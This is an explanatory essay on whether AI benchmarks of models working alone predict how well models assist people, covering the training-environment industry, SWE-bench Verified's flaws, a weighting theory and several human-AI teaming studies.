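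Building these environments is now an industry. Barber and Denain's article in Epoch AI's newsletter draws on interviews with 18 people at the companies that build them and the developers that use them. In one type of environment, the model repairs a fault in a software project and the grader checks whether the project's tests pass, much as in SWE-bench Verified. In another, the model works in a copy of Excel and might have to build a table that matches a reference solution. Interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

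The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, a two-year-old startup that sells them, has reached a valuation of $750 million. One employee of an environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one. Some companies serve both markets, including Mercor, which publishes the APEX benchmarks and sells training environments.

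Training a model on material that resembles a test can greatly raise its score. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The experiment does not show how much of any commercial model's score came from such training.

The purchases are the best evidence that graded tasks influence what developers build, because they involve large sums and change the models themselves. They are weaker evidence about the influence of public leaderboards. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected rapid growth in office tasks that meet both conditions. A company can tell that filing expense reports is valuable without a leaderboard. But the need for quantifiable tasks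 favours work that a model does alone. Interviewees wanted tasks on which a model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If each attempt needed an hour of a lawyer's time, 64 attempts at one contract would take 64 hours, while a program could grade 64 solo attempts in minutes. This pressure would remain without public leaderboards, so ways to grade assistance with less human time, including better simulated users, would do more to relieve it than closing the leaderboards.

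Barber and Denain also report that developers are increasingly interested in training environments with several exchanges between a model and a user, although benchmarks typically test a single exchange. In this case, training seems to be moving towards conversation before the tests do, which doesn't fit the critics' account well.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. Developers soon routinely included their scores on it in launch announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting these scores and recommended that other developers stop too.

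Many of the remaining tasks were faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 runs, and found serious problems in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. In one task, the tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct repair under any other name failed. If no model could solve those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84 per cent. The best reported score had already reached 80.9 per cent.

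Models had also picked up information about the tasks during training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the instructions left out. That information apparently came from the software's release notes. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

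A developer using this score to choose between two versions of a coding model could have picked the one that remembered more answers. That would affect the product, but not in the way that concerns critics of solo benchmarks. Developers may not have trained on the test deliberately, since its tasks come from public software projects that many of them use as training data anyway. OpenAI recommended replacing the test with SWE-bench Pro, which also tests models working alone.

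### A theory of how developers respond to weights

A benchmark score is normally a plain average, so every question counts equally. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) examines how much each question should count if developers will respond to the weighting. (Andreas Haupt also helped propose centaur evaluations.) The paper adapts a 1991 theory by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which holds that if an employer pays for the duties that are easy to measure, employees neglect their other duties.

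In the new version, a designer publishes the weights and a developer then decides how to spend its effort. The theory uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m, n | The number of benchmark items, and the number of ways to improve an AI model |
| a | The developer's effort on each of the n activities, such as collecting training examples |
| A | How much each activity raises the score on each item |
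| y | The scores on the m items |
| ε, Σ | Random noise in those scores, with mean zero, and its covariance matrix |
| C | How costly effort is |
| v | The weight the designer gives each item |
| w | How much society values improvement on each item |
| r | How much the developer dislikes risk |
| M | How far the developer's response to the weights moves each item |

The scores are y = Aa + ε, and the published result is the weighted sum vᵀy. (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the multiplication gives a single total.) Effort costs ½aᵀCa, which means that each extra unit costs more than the last. The developer chooses a to maximize its expected result minus the cost of effort and a penalty for risk:

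vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv

The risk penalty doesn't contain a, so it has no effect on how the developer divides its effort. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives Aᵀv = Ca, so the best effort is a = C⁻¹Aᵀv. Substituting this into Aa gives the expected scores:

AC⁻¹Aᵀv = Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ

The cost of that effort comes to ½vᵀMv. The designer wants the greatest value to society after subtracting the developer's effort and risk:

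W(v) = wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives Mw − Mv − rΣv = 0. Collecting the terms in v gives (M + rΣ)v = Mw, and so the best weights are

v\* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

An item therefore deserves more weight if society values it, if developers can improve it cheaply and if the test measures it precisely.

### Solo work and assistance as two items

Take an invented benchmark with one item for completing a task alone and one for assisting a person. Society values them equally, so both entries of w are 1, and r is also 1. Solo work is easy to improve and to measure, with improvability 4 and noise 1. Assistance has improvability 1 and noise 4, because people vary and trials with them are small. Suppose for now that training for one has no effect on the other. Each weight is then the item's improvability divided by the sum of its improvability and noise:

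- solo work: 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8
- assistance: 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

Solo work should count four times as much as assistance because the assistance measure is noisier, even though society values the two equally. So a benchmark that gives much more weight to solo work doesn't prove that its designer wanted to replace anyone. If better methods cut the noise in the assistance measure from 4 to 1, the weight on assistance rises to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

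Adding a noisy test of assistance to a benchmark and weighting it equally can be worse for society than leaving assistance out. With the noisy measure, the best benchmark with equal weights gives society a net value W of 1.25, compared with 1.6 for a benchmark that ignores assistance. With the more precise measure, equal weights give about 1.79, which is better than ignoring assistance.

The noise in solo benchmarks is not negligible either, particularly among the top models. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines 14 leaderboards and finds that luck inflates the winner's score by more than one percentage point on seven of them. On 12, the benchmark cannot confidently separate several models at the top. The example may therefore exaggerate how precisely solo benchmarks distinguish the best few models.

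The assumption that the two skills don't affect each other matters far more. The entries of M off its diagonal show how much rewarding one item moves the other. If they are positive, training for solo work also improves assistance, perhaps because a model that understands contracts better drafts better clauses and gives better advice. They could also be negative. A model that learns never to stop and ask a question may become a worse colleague, and engineers who spend their time on solo agents have less time for anything else. Keeping all the other numbers from the original example, with the noisy assistance measure, and choosing the best weights in each case gives:

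| Off-diagonal entry | Assistance when only solo work counts | Assistance when both count |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

Zero in the last two columns means no change from where the developer started. The critics' claim depends on the sign and size of the entry. If the entry is 1, a benchmark that scores only solo work still produces most of the available improvement in assistance, which leaves critics little to object to. If the entry is zero, that benchmark produces no improvement in assistance. If the entry is negative, it makes AI models worse at assisting, and so does the best combined benchmark, though by less.

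Comparing how models rank alone and as assistants gives only indirect evidence of whether training on solo tasks improves assistance, since the two rankings could agree even if the training had no such effect. Researchers could estimate the effect directly by giving copies of one model different amounts of solo training and measuring how well each copy helps people.

The basic theory has only one developer, but real developers also compete with one another. Haupt and his co-authors extend the theory to two identical developers competing for a prize that goes to the one with the higher score. The formula keeps the same form, but a quantity that depends on the prize replaces r.

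### What happened when Haupt and colleagues audited real questions

Haupt and his co-authors applied the three criteria to OLMES, a standard collection of older question-and-answer benchmarks that includes MMLU. To estimate social value, they used WORKBank, a survey that asked workers which tasks they wanted AI to automate or help with. An AI judge matched each benchmark question to the five most relevant types of work activity, and closer matches counted for more.

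Weighted in this way for automation, only 6 per cent of the matches fell on activities where workers welcomed AI both to automate the work and to assist with it. Between 27 and 29 per cent fell on activities where workers wanted little or no AI. Of 317 questions compared by their value for automation and for augmentation, eight were on the welfare frontier, meaning that no other question did at least as well on both and better on one. None of the 52 maths questions was among the eight.

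The cheapest way to improve performance also varied. It was training on worked examples for half of the questions, reinforcement learning for about a third, and further basic training on large amounts of text for only 14 per cent. Improving performance on questions in this last group cost a median of 29 times as much as on those in the first. A plain average gives developers no reason to pay the extra cost, so they will tend to choose the cheaper improvements.

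These results support the idea that equal weighting can misdirect effort, but the test conditions were very different from those of today's agents. The cost estimates come from AI models with four billion parameters, and the noise estimates from models with 410 million, far smaller than the leading systems. The questions are old, have very short answers, and don't involve a person working with the model. Workers' preferences are also only part of social value. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that the low ranking of maths leaves out its value to science and long-run innovation. The audit scores the three criteria separately and doesn't calculate a final set of weights. It also doesn't measure how solo training affects assistance, so it can't fill in the off-diagonal entry on which the critics' claim depends.

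### Whether the benchmark or the plan came first

The designer of a benchmark and the developer are often the same company, although the theory treats them as different parties with different aims. OpenAI wrote GDPval and SWE-bench Verified. Sierra wrote tau-bench and Cognition wrote FrontierCode, and each benchmark tests the kind of AI product the company sells. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and used o3's score on it to advertise the model at the end of 2024.

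A company that writes its own test may be measuring something it has already decided to build. *VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a safety test for mental-health chatbots, describes an innocent case, in which a developer may release a test along with a new model because no existing test covers something the model can do. In a less innocent case, the developer has trained the model with access to the test and releases both to make its product look better than the competition. In both cases the company's plan comes before the benchmark, so the benchmark can't be the reason for it.

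OpenAI's handling of SWE-bench Verified fits this account fairly well. The company says it tracks progress in autonomous software engineering as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. When the benchmark stopped working, OpenAI replaced it but kept the goal. But the replacement also tests models working alone, so the incentive hardly changed, and the episode can't show what OpenAI would have done if the standard test had measured how well models assist people.

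A benchmark that comes out of one company's plans can also influence another company's plans. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for writing GDPval, xAI and Anthropic now appear on leaderboards that use its tasks, and they could lose customers if they score poorly. SWE-bench began as an academic project in 2023, and environment companies later sold developers training tasks in much the same form, each with a software project, a fault and a set of tests. According to Barber and Denain, coding environments have since started to include other tools engineers use, such as GitHub and work-tracking systems. SWE-bench plausibly influenced the form of the early training tasks. It is much less clear that it made developers interested in automating software work, since coding was a huge market and programs could already check code.

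There is fairly strong evidence that tests influence how developers train and present models for work they already want to automate, but only weak evidence on whether tests made them want to automate it. A respected outside benchmark for assistance would offer a way to find out. If developers that had shown little interest in assistance began buying training environments with human or simulated partners soon after the benchmark appeared, mainly for the occupations it covered, that would suggest that the benchmark, rather than their existing plans, prompted the change.

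## Whether the best model working alone is also the best assistant

If benchmarks of models working alone ranked them in the same order as tests of how well they assist people, a law firm could choose its drafting model from an ordinary leaderboard. Most studies that compare the two rankings using real people tested a handful of models from 2023 and 2024. The tests that include today's leading models use another AI model in place of the person.

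### Why the most accurate model can be a worse teammate

Researchers suspected before ChatGPT that the best model working alone might not be the best assistant. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) considers a person who either accepts a machine's recommendation or works out the answer without it. If the person can tell when the machine is likely to be wrong, its errors in those cases do little harm to the team's results, because the person takes over. Errors that the person accepts do more harm, but training a machine purely for accuracy ignores this difference.

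In an invented example, an officer who decides benefit claims is right 80 per cent of the time without help. Model X is right on 85 per cent of claims but reports the same uncertainty for every one. Model Y is right on only 80 per cent overall, but it marks 60 per cent of claims as clear and is right on 98 per cent of those. On the rest, it is right slightly more than half the time.

- With model X, the officer can't spot the bad recommendations and does best to accept them all. The team is right 85 per cent of the time.
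- With model Y, the officer accepts the clear claims and decides the rest. If the officer is as good on those as on any others, the team is right 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 80 = 90.8 per cent of the time.

The team makes about six fewer mistakes per hundred claims with Y, the less accurate model, but the officer still has to decide 40 of those claims. Y is the better choice only if avoiding one mistake is worth the work of deciding about seven claims.

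Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to maximize the team's expected result, given the same factors: the person's accuracy, the value of the person's time and the penalty for a mistake. On real datasets, the most accurate model did not always give the best expected team result. However, the experiments used a simulated person who always made the best use of the model's confidence, which real people don't always do.

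In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues had a strong chess engine share one side of the board with a much weaker engine, in some cases one trained to imitate human players. In one version, a coin toss decided which partner made each move. In another, one partner named a type of piece and the other chose a move for it. A standard top engine plays moves that are excellent if an equally good player makes the next one, but a weak partner can ruin the resulting position. The researchers trained engines to allow for the partner, and these did better than the standard engine in the shared games despite being weaker at ordinary chess.

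These experiments show that developers who train a model for teamwork can get a better teammate by giving up some of its solo performance. Language models are trained for many things at once, so researchers would need to measure how much their ranking when working alone differs from their ranking as assistants.

### A weaker model as the worker

Pattaraphon Kenny Wongchamcharoen, Kris Gulati, Min Min Fong and Abhishek Nagaraj built *CentaurBench* to test whether the best model working alone is also the best assistant. It has seven tasks based on real work. In automation mode, a model produces the deliverable itself. In augmentation mode, the same model writes guidance for a weaker model, which then produces the deliverable. The weaker model is always the same, so differences in its output should come from the guidance. A panel of language models compares the deliverables in pairs, using a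 marking guide for each task and without knowing which model was behind each one. The researchers repeated the procedure ten times.

On five of the seven tasks, the model that did best working alone was not the best assistant. This count treats a close second place as a loss, so it doesn't show how much worse the help was.

On three tasks, the worker also produced better work without guidance than with guidance from any of the models. Averaged over the tasks, only one model's guidance was better than none. The paper cites earlier economic research on the "curse of knowledge", which found that well-informed people have trouble ignoring what they know when they predict what others will do. Strong models may similarly have written instructions that only a strong model could carry out, much as the chess engine set up positions that its partner couldn't play.

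The worker in *CentaurBench* is a model, not a person, so the results apply only loosely to offices. A lawyer can skip advice that looks wrong, and knows things about the client that nobody wrote down. A weak model may follow whatever advice it is given, which would make bad advice more harmful to it than to a lawyer. But a lawyer may also skim or distrust good advice. *CentaurBench* is direct evidence for anyone choosing a model to supervise cheaper models. For a firm choosing an assistant for its staff, it is a reason to doubt the ranking of models working alone, but it doesn't provide a better ranking.

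### Models as members of a team

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 models, including several of the strongest available this autumn. Their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark has 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork, such as drawing out a fact that a colleague hasn't thought to mention, or checking work left by a weaker model. A model attempts each task first alone with all the facts, then in a team where everyone behaves well, and finally in a team where a colleague causes a problem. The teamwork score comes from this last version and counts only the tasks that the model solved alone, so a model doesn't lose marks as a teammate for lacking the medical or coding knowledge a task requires.

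In two tasks, the benchmark revealed differences between models that a solo test would have rated equal. In the first, the model is a buyer in a university's purchasing team. A supplier writes that prices will rise by 9 per cent on Monday, when a colleague on leave has an order for £18,640 planned. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early, which saved £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders. In the second, a colleague's surgery list put a patient with a latex allergy in the wrong place. Opus checked the list and Astra didn't. Both models could do both tasks when working alone.

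There are no people in these teams. The colleague who causes the problem speaks scripted lines, and AI judges decide which line comes next. The other teammates are smaller language models. To check the judges, two people labeled 40 messages and agreed with the judges on 33. Wu and colleagues leave teams with live human members to future work, and expect differences particularly in emotional intelligence, conflict and communication.

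Even so, the benchmark provides the best support yet for the view that solo scores are good enough. Across 17 models, the teamwork score has a correlation of 0.92 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which summarizes ability in agentic tasks, coding, science and general knowledge. A correlation of 1 would mean that either score could be calculated exactly from the other, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. The index accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in teamwork scores. The correlation is more impressive because the benchmark leaves out tasks that a model can't do alone.

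### Correlated and interchangeable

Two measures can be highly correlated and still be bad substitutes for each other. The 17 models range from 11.6 on the index for gpt-oss-120b to 57.6 for Opus 5.5, and hardly any buyer is choosing between those two. The six models that score above 50 on the index look like this:

| Model | Capability index | Teamwork score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.6 | 71.0 |
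| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56.0 | 65.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.4 | 65.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.7 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.6 | 76.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.8 | 74.5 |

Among these six models, the three best teammates have the three lowest index scores. The correlation is about −0.5, so the strong agreement across all 17 models does not hold among them. Six models are far too few to conclude that ability makes a model a worse teammate, and the pattern may be a difference between companies, since Anthropic made the three models at the top of the table.

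The size of the typical error explains how this can happen. If s is the standard deviation of the teamwork scores (a measure of their spread) and r is the correlation, a prediction from the index will typically miss by about

s × √(1 − r²)

For the 17 models, s is about 16 points and r is 0.92, so the typical miss is about 6 points. That is about a tenth of the 57-point gap between the best and worst teammates, but more than half of the 11-point gap within the top six.

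A buyer who took the model with the highest index score would get Opus 5.5, which has a teamwork score of 71.0. Choosing at random would give an average of 53.4 from all 17 models and 71.5 from the top six by index score. The index is therefore very useful for drawing up a shortlist but, on these figures, doesn't help a buyer choose from it.

Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 are less than one point apart on the index but 11 points apart in teamwork. The teamwork gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of tasks, although it is the largest that Wu and colleagues report between models of similar ability, and most pairs will be closer. Argon's lead over Opus 5.5 is less certain because their margins of error overlap.

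Some of the 11 points also depend on a debatable scoring rule. In the conflict tasks, a model has to find the best split of resources for both sides while its colleague pushes for a different one. In one task, Opus 5.5 proposed the best possible split, worth 39 points in total, but failed the test because it accepted a split worth 37 when the colleague threatened to walk away. Many managers would call that good judgement. If the conflict score instead reflects the final deal's total value to both sides, the gap between Argon and Fable 5.1 falls to about 8 points, though Opus still ranks behind Argon, Astra and Sol.

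The index also uses each model's highest reasoning setting, while most of the teamwork scores come from the default. For the ten models with an index score at the setting Wu and colleagues used, the correlation is 0.85, so the index is a somewhat poorer guide than the headline figure suggests.

### Programmers

Differences between models tend to shrink when people work with them. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete short coding tasks. Some worked without AI, and the others used one of seven models, which either suggested code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window. The models saw the task description only if the programmer typed it in, so programmers had to explain what they wanted, as they would at work.

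Programmers without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with GPT-3.5 were 78 seconds faster, those with CodeLlama-34b 64 seconds faster and those with GPT-4o 60 seconds faster. Those with CodeLlama-7b, the weakest model, were about 10 seconds slower. Only the speedup with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no group completed significantly more tasks than the programmers without AI.

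The weakest model on benchmarks was also the worst assistant, as a defender of solo benchmarks would expect. Among stronger models, benchmark gains were less closely matched by gains in people's speed. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19 per cent higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and people worked 22.8 per cent faster with it. GPT-3.5 scored 85 per cent higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people worked only 8.3 per cent faster with it. The margin of error on that last figure runs from 11 per cent slower to 25 per cent faster. With only 25 to 35 people in most groups, the study can't establish that GPT-3.5 helped more, but it can't rule out a worthwhile difference either.

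GPT-4o was the strongest of the models, but people using it were not significantly faster than those using GPT-3.5. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers ran the GPT-4o group later and did not randomly assign people to it along with the rest.

The type of task seems to have mattered as much as the model. People with AI took 26.3 per cent less time to rearrange data, but 11.4 per cent longer to solve algorithm problems, which came from HumanEval itself. The evidence for this difference is only suggestive, but it raises doubts about the benchmark, since the models helped least on the kind of problem used to rank them.

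Asking users which model they like doesn't reliably identify the best assistant. Programmers accepted 15 per cent of GPT-3.5's code suggestions and only 5 per cent of CodeLlama-34b's, although the two models saved them similar amounts of time. LMArena votes also predict teamwork on the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark less well (a correlation of 0.76) than the capability index does.

### Exam questions with a person in between

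For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgements from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The 650 people in the main study each answered some questions alone and others with the help of either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They earned ten cents for each correct answer.

Working alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, its lead fell to 9 points among those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who tried the question themselves first. Someone choosing between the models by their solo accuracy would have picked the better assistant but greatly overestimated how much the choice mattered.

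The accuracy gap between GPT-4o and Llama narrowed when people used them, for two reasons. People gave the chatbot less information than the benchmark does, for example by leaving out part of the question or the answer options, and this hurt GPT-4o more because its accuracy was higher to begin with. They also caught some of the chatbot's mistakes, which helped Llama more because it made more of them.

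Chang and colleagues also compared results question by question. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using that model was only about 0.45. It would have been about 0.9 if people with a chatbot performed just like the chatbot alone. A solo test can be poor at predicting which questions people will get right and still put two models in the right order, as it did here. The low correlation matters more to a firm deciding which jobs to give to staff with AI. A model's high accuracy on a type of contract is weak evidence that lawyers using it will do well on that type.

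Some of the mismatch came from the answer format. Many benchmarks require the model to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Scores from this method differed by an average of 21 points from the results of people using the models. When the researchers let the models answer freely, as a chatbot does, the difference fell to 10 points. Evaluators could make this change without recruiting participants.

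### The person's own skill with AI

Users differ widely, which the averages don't show. Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025) analysed data on 667 people using item response theory, which exam boards use to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The simplest form of the method uses the same curve as LMArena's ratings, but it pairs a person with a question instead of one model with another.

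Riedl and Weidmann estimate people's ability to solve problems alone and their ability to solve them with AI, and find that the two are distinct, so a person who is good at solving problems alone is not necessarily good at solving them with a chatbot.

People who were better at working out what others know and think did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. This skill also varied from moment to moment, and the quality of the AI's replies varied with it. These findings fit the results from *ChatBench*, since a user who realizes that the chatbot can't see the answer options will type them in.

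GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8b by 23, so again the models ranked in the same order, with a modest gap. Riedl and Weidmann have shown that uplift depends on the person as well as the model, but not that different models suit different people. If some models do suit some people better, a single ranking of assistants would be as misleading as a single ranking of models working alone, and a firm would have to test models with its own staff.

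### The public and medical advice

The largest gap between models alone and people using them comes from medicine. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

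When the models received the whole scenario, they suggested at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, significantly less often than the group without an assigned chatbot.

| | Model alone: named a relevant condition | In conversation: model mentioned one | Relevant conditions in the person's answer (95% interval) |
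|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Usual sources | | | 0.55–0.67 |

The models' ranking changes from column to column. Llama 3 was best alone. Command R+ was worst alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, yet its users included one in their answers least often. Most of these differences are within the margins of error, and three models are too few to rank assistants. The results for choice of care are clearer. Alone, GPT-4o chose correctly in 64.7 per cent of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8 per cent, but this 16-point advantage did not carry over to users. Neither model's users differed significantly from the group using its usual sources, and about 43 per cent of all participants' answers were correct.

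Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed and a doctor would have asked for. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also gave people too much to sort through. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were right. People then listed an average of 1.33 conditions and were right 38.7 per cent of the time, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones.

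The models' scores on medical exam questions didn't predict these failures. The researchers selected 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, to match the ten scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20 per cent of its users got that scenario right. Tests with simulated users in place of the participants didn't predict the failures either.

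The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and much better models have come out since. A current model might well ask about the missing symptoms. But exam scores were already high in 2024, so even higher scores would not be evidence that models had become better at asking.

### Whether better models close the gap

A defender of solo benchmarks can argue that general capability improves both solo work and assistance, and that any gap between them is a temporary weakness of early models. Much of the evidence fits this view. The correlation of 0.92 is strong, and in *ChatBench* and in Riedl and Weidmann's data the stronger model also gave more help. Stronger models also lose less when they work in a team. When their colleagues behave well, the flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic score only about 3 points lower in a team than alone, while open-weight models, which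 anyone can download and run, score 17 points lower.

*ChatBench* allows a crude estimate of how much of a model's solo ability reaches the user. One model led the other by 25 points when working alone, and the people using it led by 5 to 9 points, between a fifth and a bit over a third of that gap. In the theory of weighted benchmarks, this would correspond to a positive off-diagonal entry, meaning that rewarding solo work also improves assistance. It would count against the stronger version of the critics' claim, that solo training makes models worse assistants. But the two models came from different companies and differ in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of solo training.

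The same doubt applies to the high correlation in the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark. The companies with the most capable models also have the most money to spend on training them for long conversations. Wu and colleagues suspect that differences in this kind of training explain much of the gap between closed and open-weight models, which is widest in sharing information and taking initiative. If they are right, good teamwork comes partly from training for it, and training a model only for solo work would not be enough to produce it.

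Letting a model reason for longer is another way to make it more capable, but it doesn't improve every part of teamwork. It raised the overall teamwork scores of five of the six models tested by 2.7 to 5.7 points. The models took initiative more often and responded better to an upset colleague. But all six got worse at the conflict tasks, mostly because they gave in more often. Opus 5.5 gave in in 90 per cent of runs at its default setting and 96 per cent with more reasoning.

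The most direct evidence against the reply comes from an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with or without AI. Graders marked the work from 0 to 7, and people averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. Models trained with more computing power did better work on their own, but people's work was about equally good whether they used a small early model or one of the largest.

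The people with AI also finished much faster, which matters as well as quality. Perhaps they stopped once the work was good enough, so a better model gave them more free time rather than better work. Or perhaps they didn't recognize the better model's improvements and edited them out. In either case, a firm that cares only about the quality of its staff's work would have no reason to pay for the better model. To get the higher quality that the newest models can produce, it would have to let them work alone, which would push it towards replacing people even if nobody published benchmark scores.

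## When a person and an AI together do better than either alone

Testing people and AI as a team makes most sense if the people add something. If a model's contracts are just as good without a lawyer, a firm can choose its model by solo score and skip the more expensive team test. So the case for team evaluation depends partly on synergy, where the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, and not just on uplift, where the team does better than the person alone. A lawyer could achieve uplift by handing in, unread, a draft from a model that writes better contracts than the lawyer does.

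### What a person has to add to a more accurate AI

Take an invented yes/no task, such as deciding whether a clause is enforceable. A person is right 80 per cent of the time and an AI 90 per cent. Their errors are independent, so a question that fools one is no more likely to fool the other. On average, 100 questions turn out like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
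| Person wrong | 18 | 2 |

When the person and the AI agree, the team gives the shared answer. They disagree on 26 questions, and somebody has to choose between their answers. Choosing at random gets 13 of the 26 right, for a total of 85. That is five points better than the person alone and five points worse than the AI alone.

The AI is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements, so if the person always sides with it, the team scores 90 per cent, the same as the AI alone. The team beats the AI only if the person picks the right side in more than 18 disagreements, or about 69 per cent of them. A person who always picked correctly would bring the team to 98 per cent.

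For a person with accuracy p and an AI with accuracy a, the share of questions on which they disagree is

d = p(1 − a) + a(1 − p)

If the person picks the right side in a share q of the disagreements, the team's accuracy is pa + dq. To beat the AI, q has to be higher than a(1 − p) / d, and the most the person can add is p(1 − a). With the person still at 80 per cent, a better AI changes the figures quickly:

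| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 questions | Share the person must get right | Most the person can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26 | 69% | 8 points |
| 95% | 23 | 83% | 4 points |
| 99% | 20.6 | 96% | 0.8 points |

It is generous to assume that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. If the person and the 90 per cent AI were both wrong on six questions in 100 instead of two, the person could add at most four points, and would have to settle 78 per cent of disagreements correctly for the team to match the AI alone. The person can improve on the AI only where the AI is wrong and the person would have been right, so a slightly less accurate person who makes different mistakes from the AI can be the better partner.

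### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They compared results on different scales using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples.

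| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person is stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI is stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

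On average, people did clearly better with AI than without it, but the two together did not do better than the stronger one alone. Judged only by what the researchers measured, an employer would have done better to use whichever was stronger by itself.

Relative to the stronger partner, teams did better on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, than on decision tasks. But the estimate for creation tasks rests on 34 of the 370 effect sizes and its interval includes zero, so the data don't show that teams beat the stronger partner at creative work.

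The last two rows differ in how much uplift is needed for synergy. Where the person is stronger alone, the person is the baseline, so any uplift counts as synergy. The figure of +0.46 therefore means that advice from a weaker AI helped capable people, which is useful to know but is an easier test to pass than "synergy" suggests. Where the AI is stronger, the same amount of uplift may leave the team well short of the AI.

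Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one study. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. When it was identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. The yes/no arithmetic fits this for the hotel reviews. If errors were independent, people chose correctly in about 60 per cent of their disagreements with the AI, whereas always siding with the AI would have been right in about 69 per cent.

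In almost all these experiments, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision. Only three assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Those three showed a small gain on average, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it's unclear whether dividing the work this way helps or hurts. The review also left out any task that a person or an AI can't do alone, and a partnership might matter most for those tasks.

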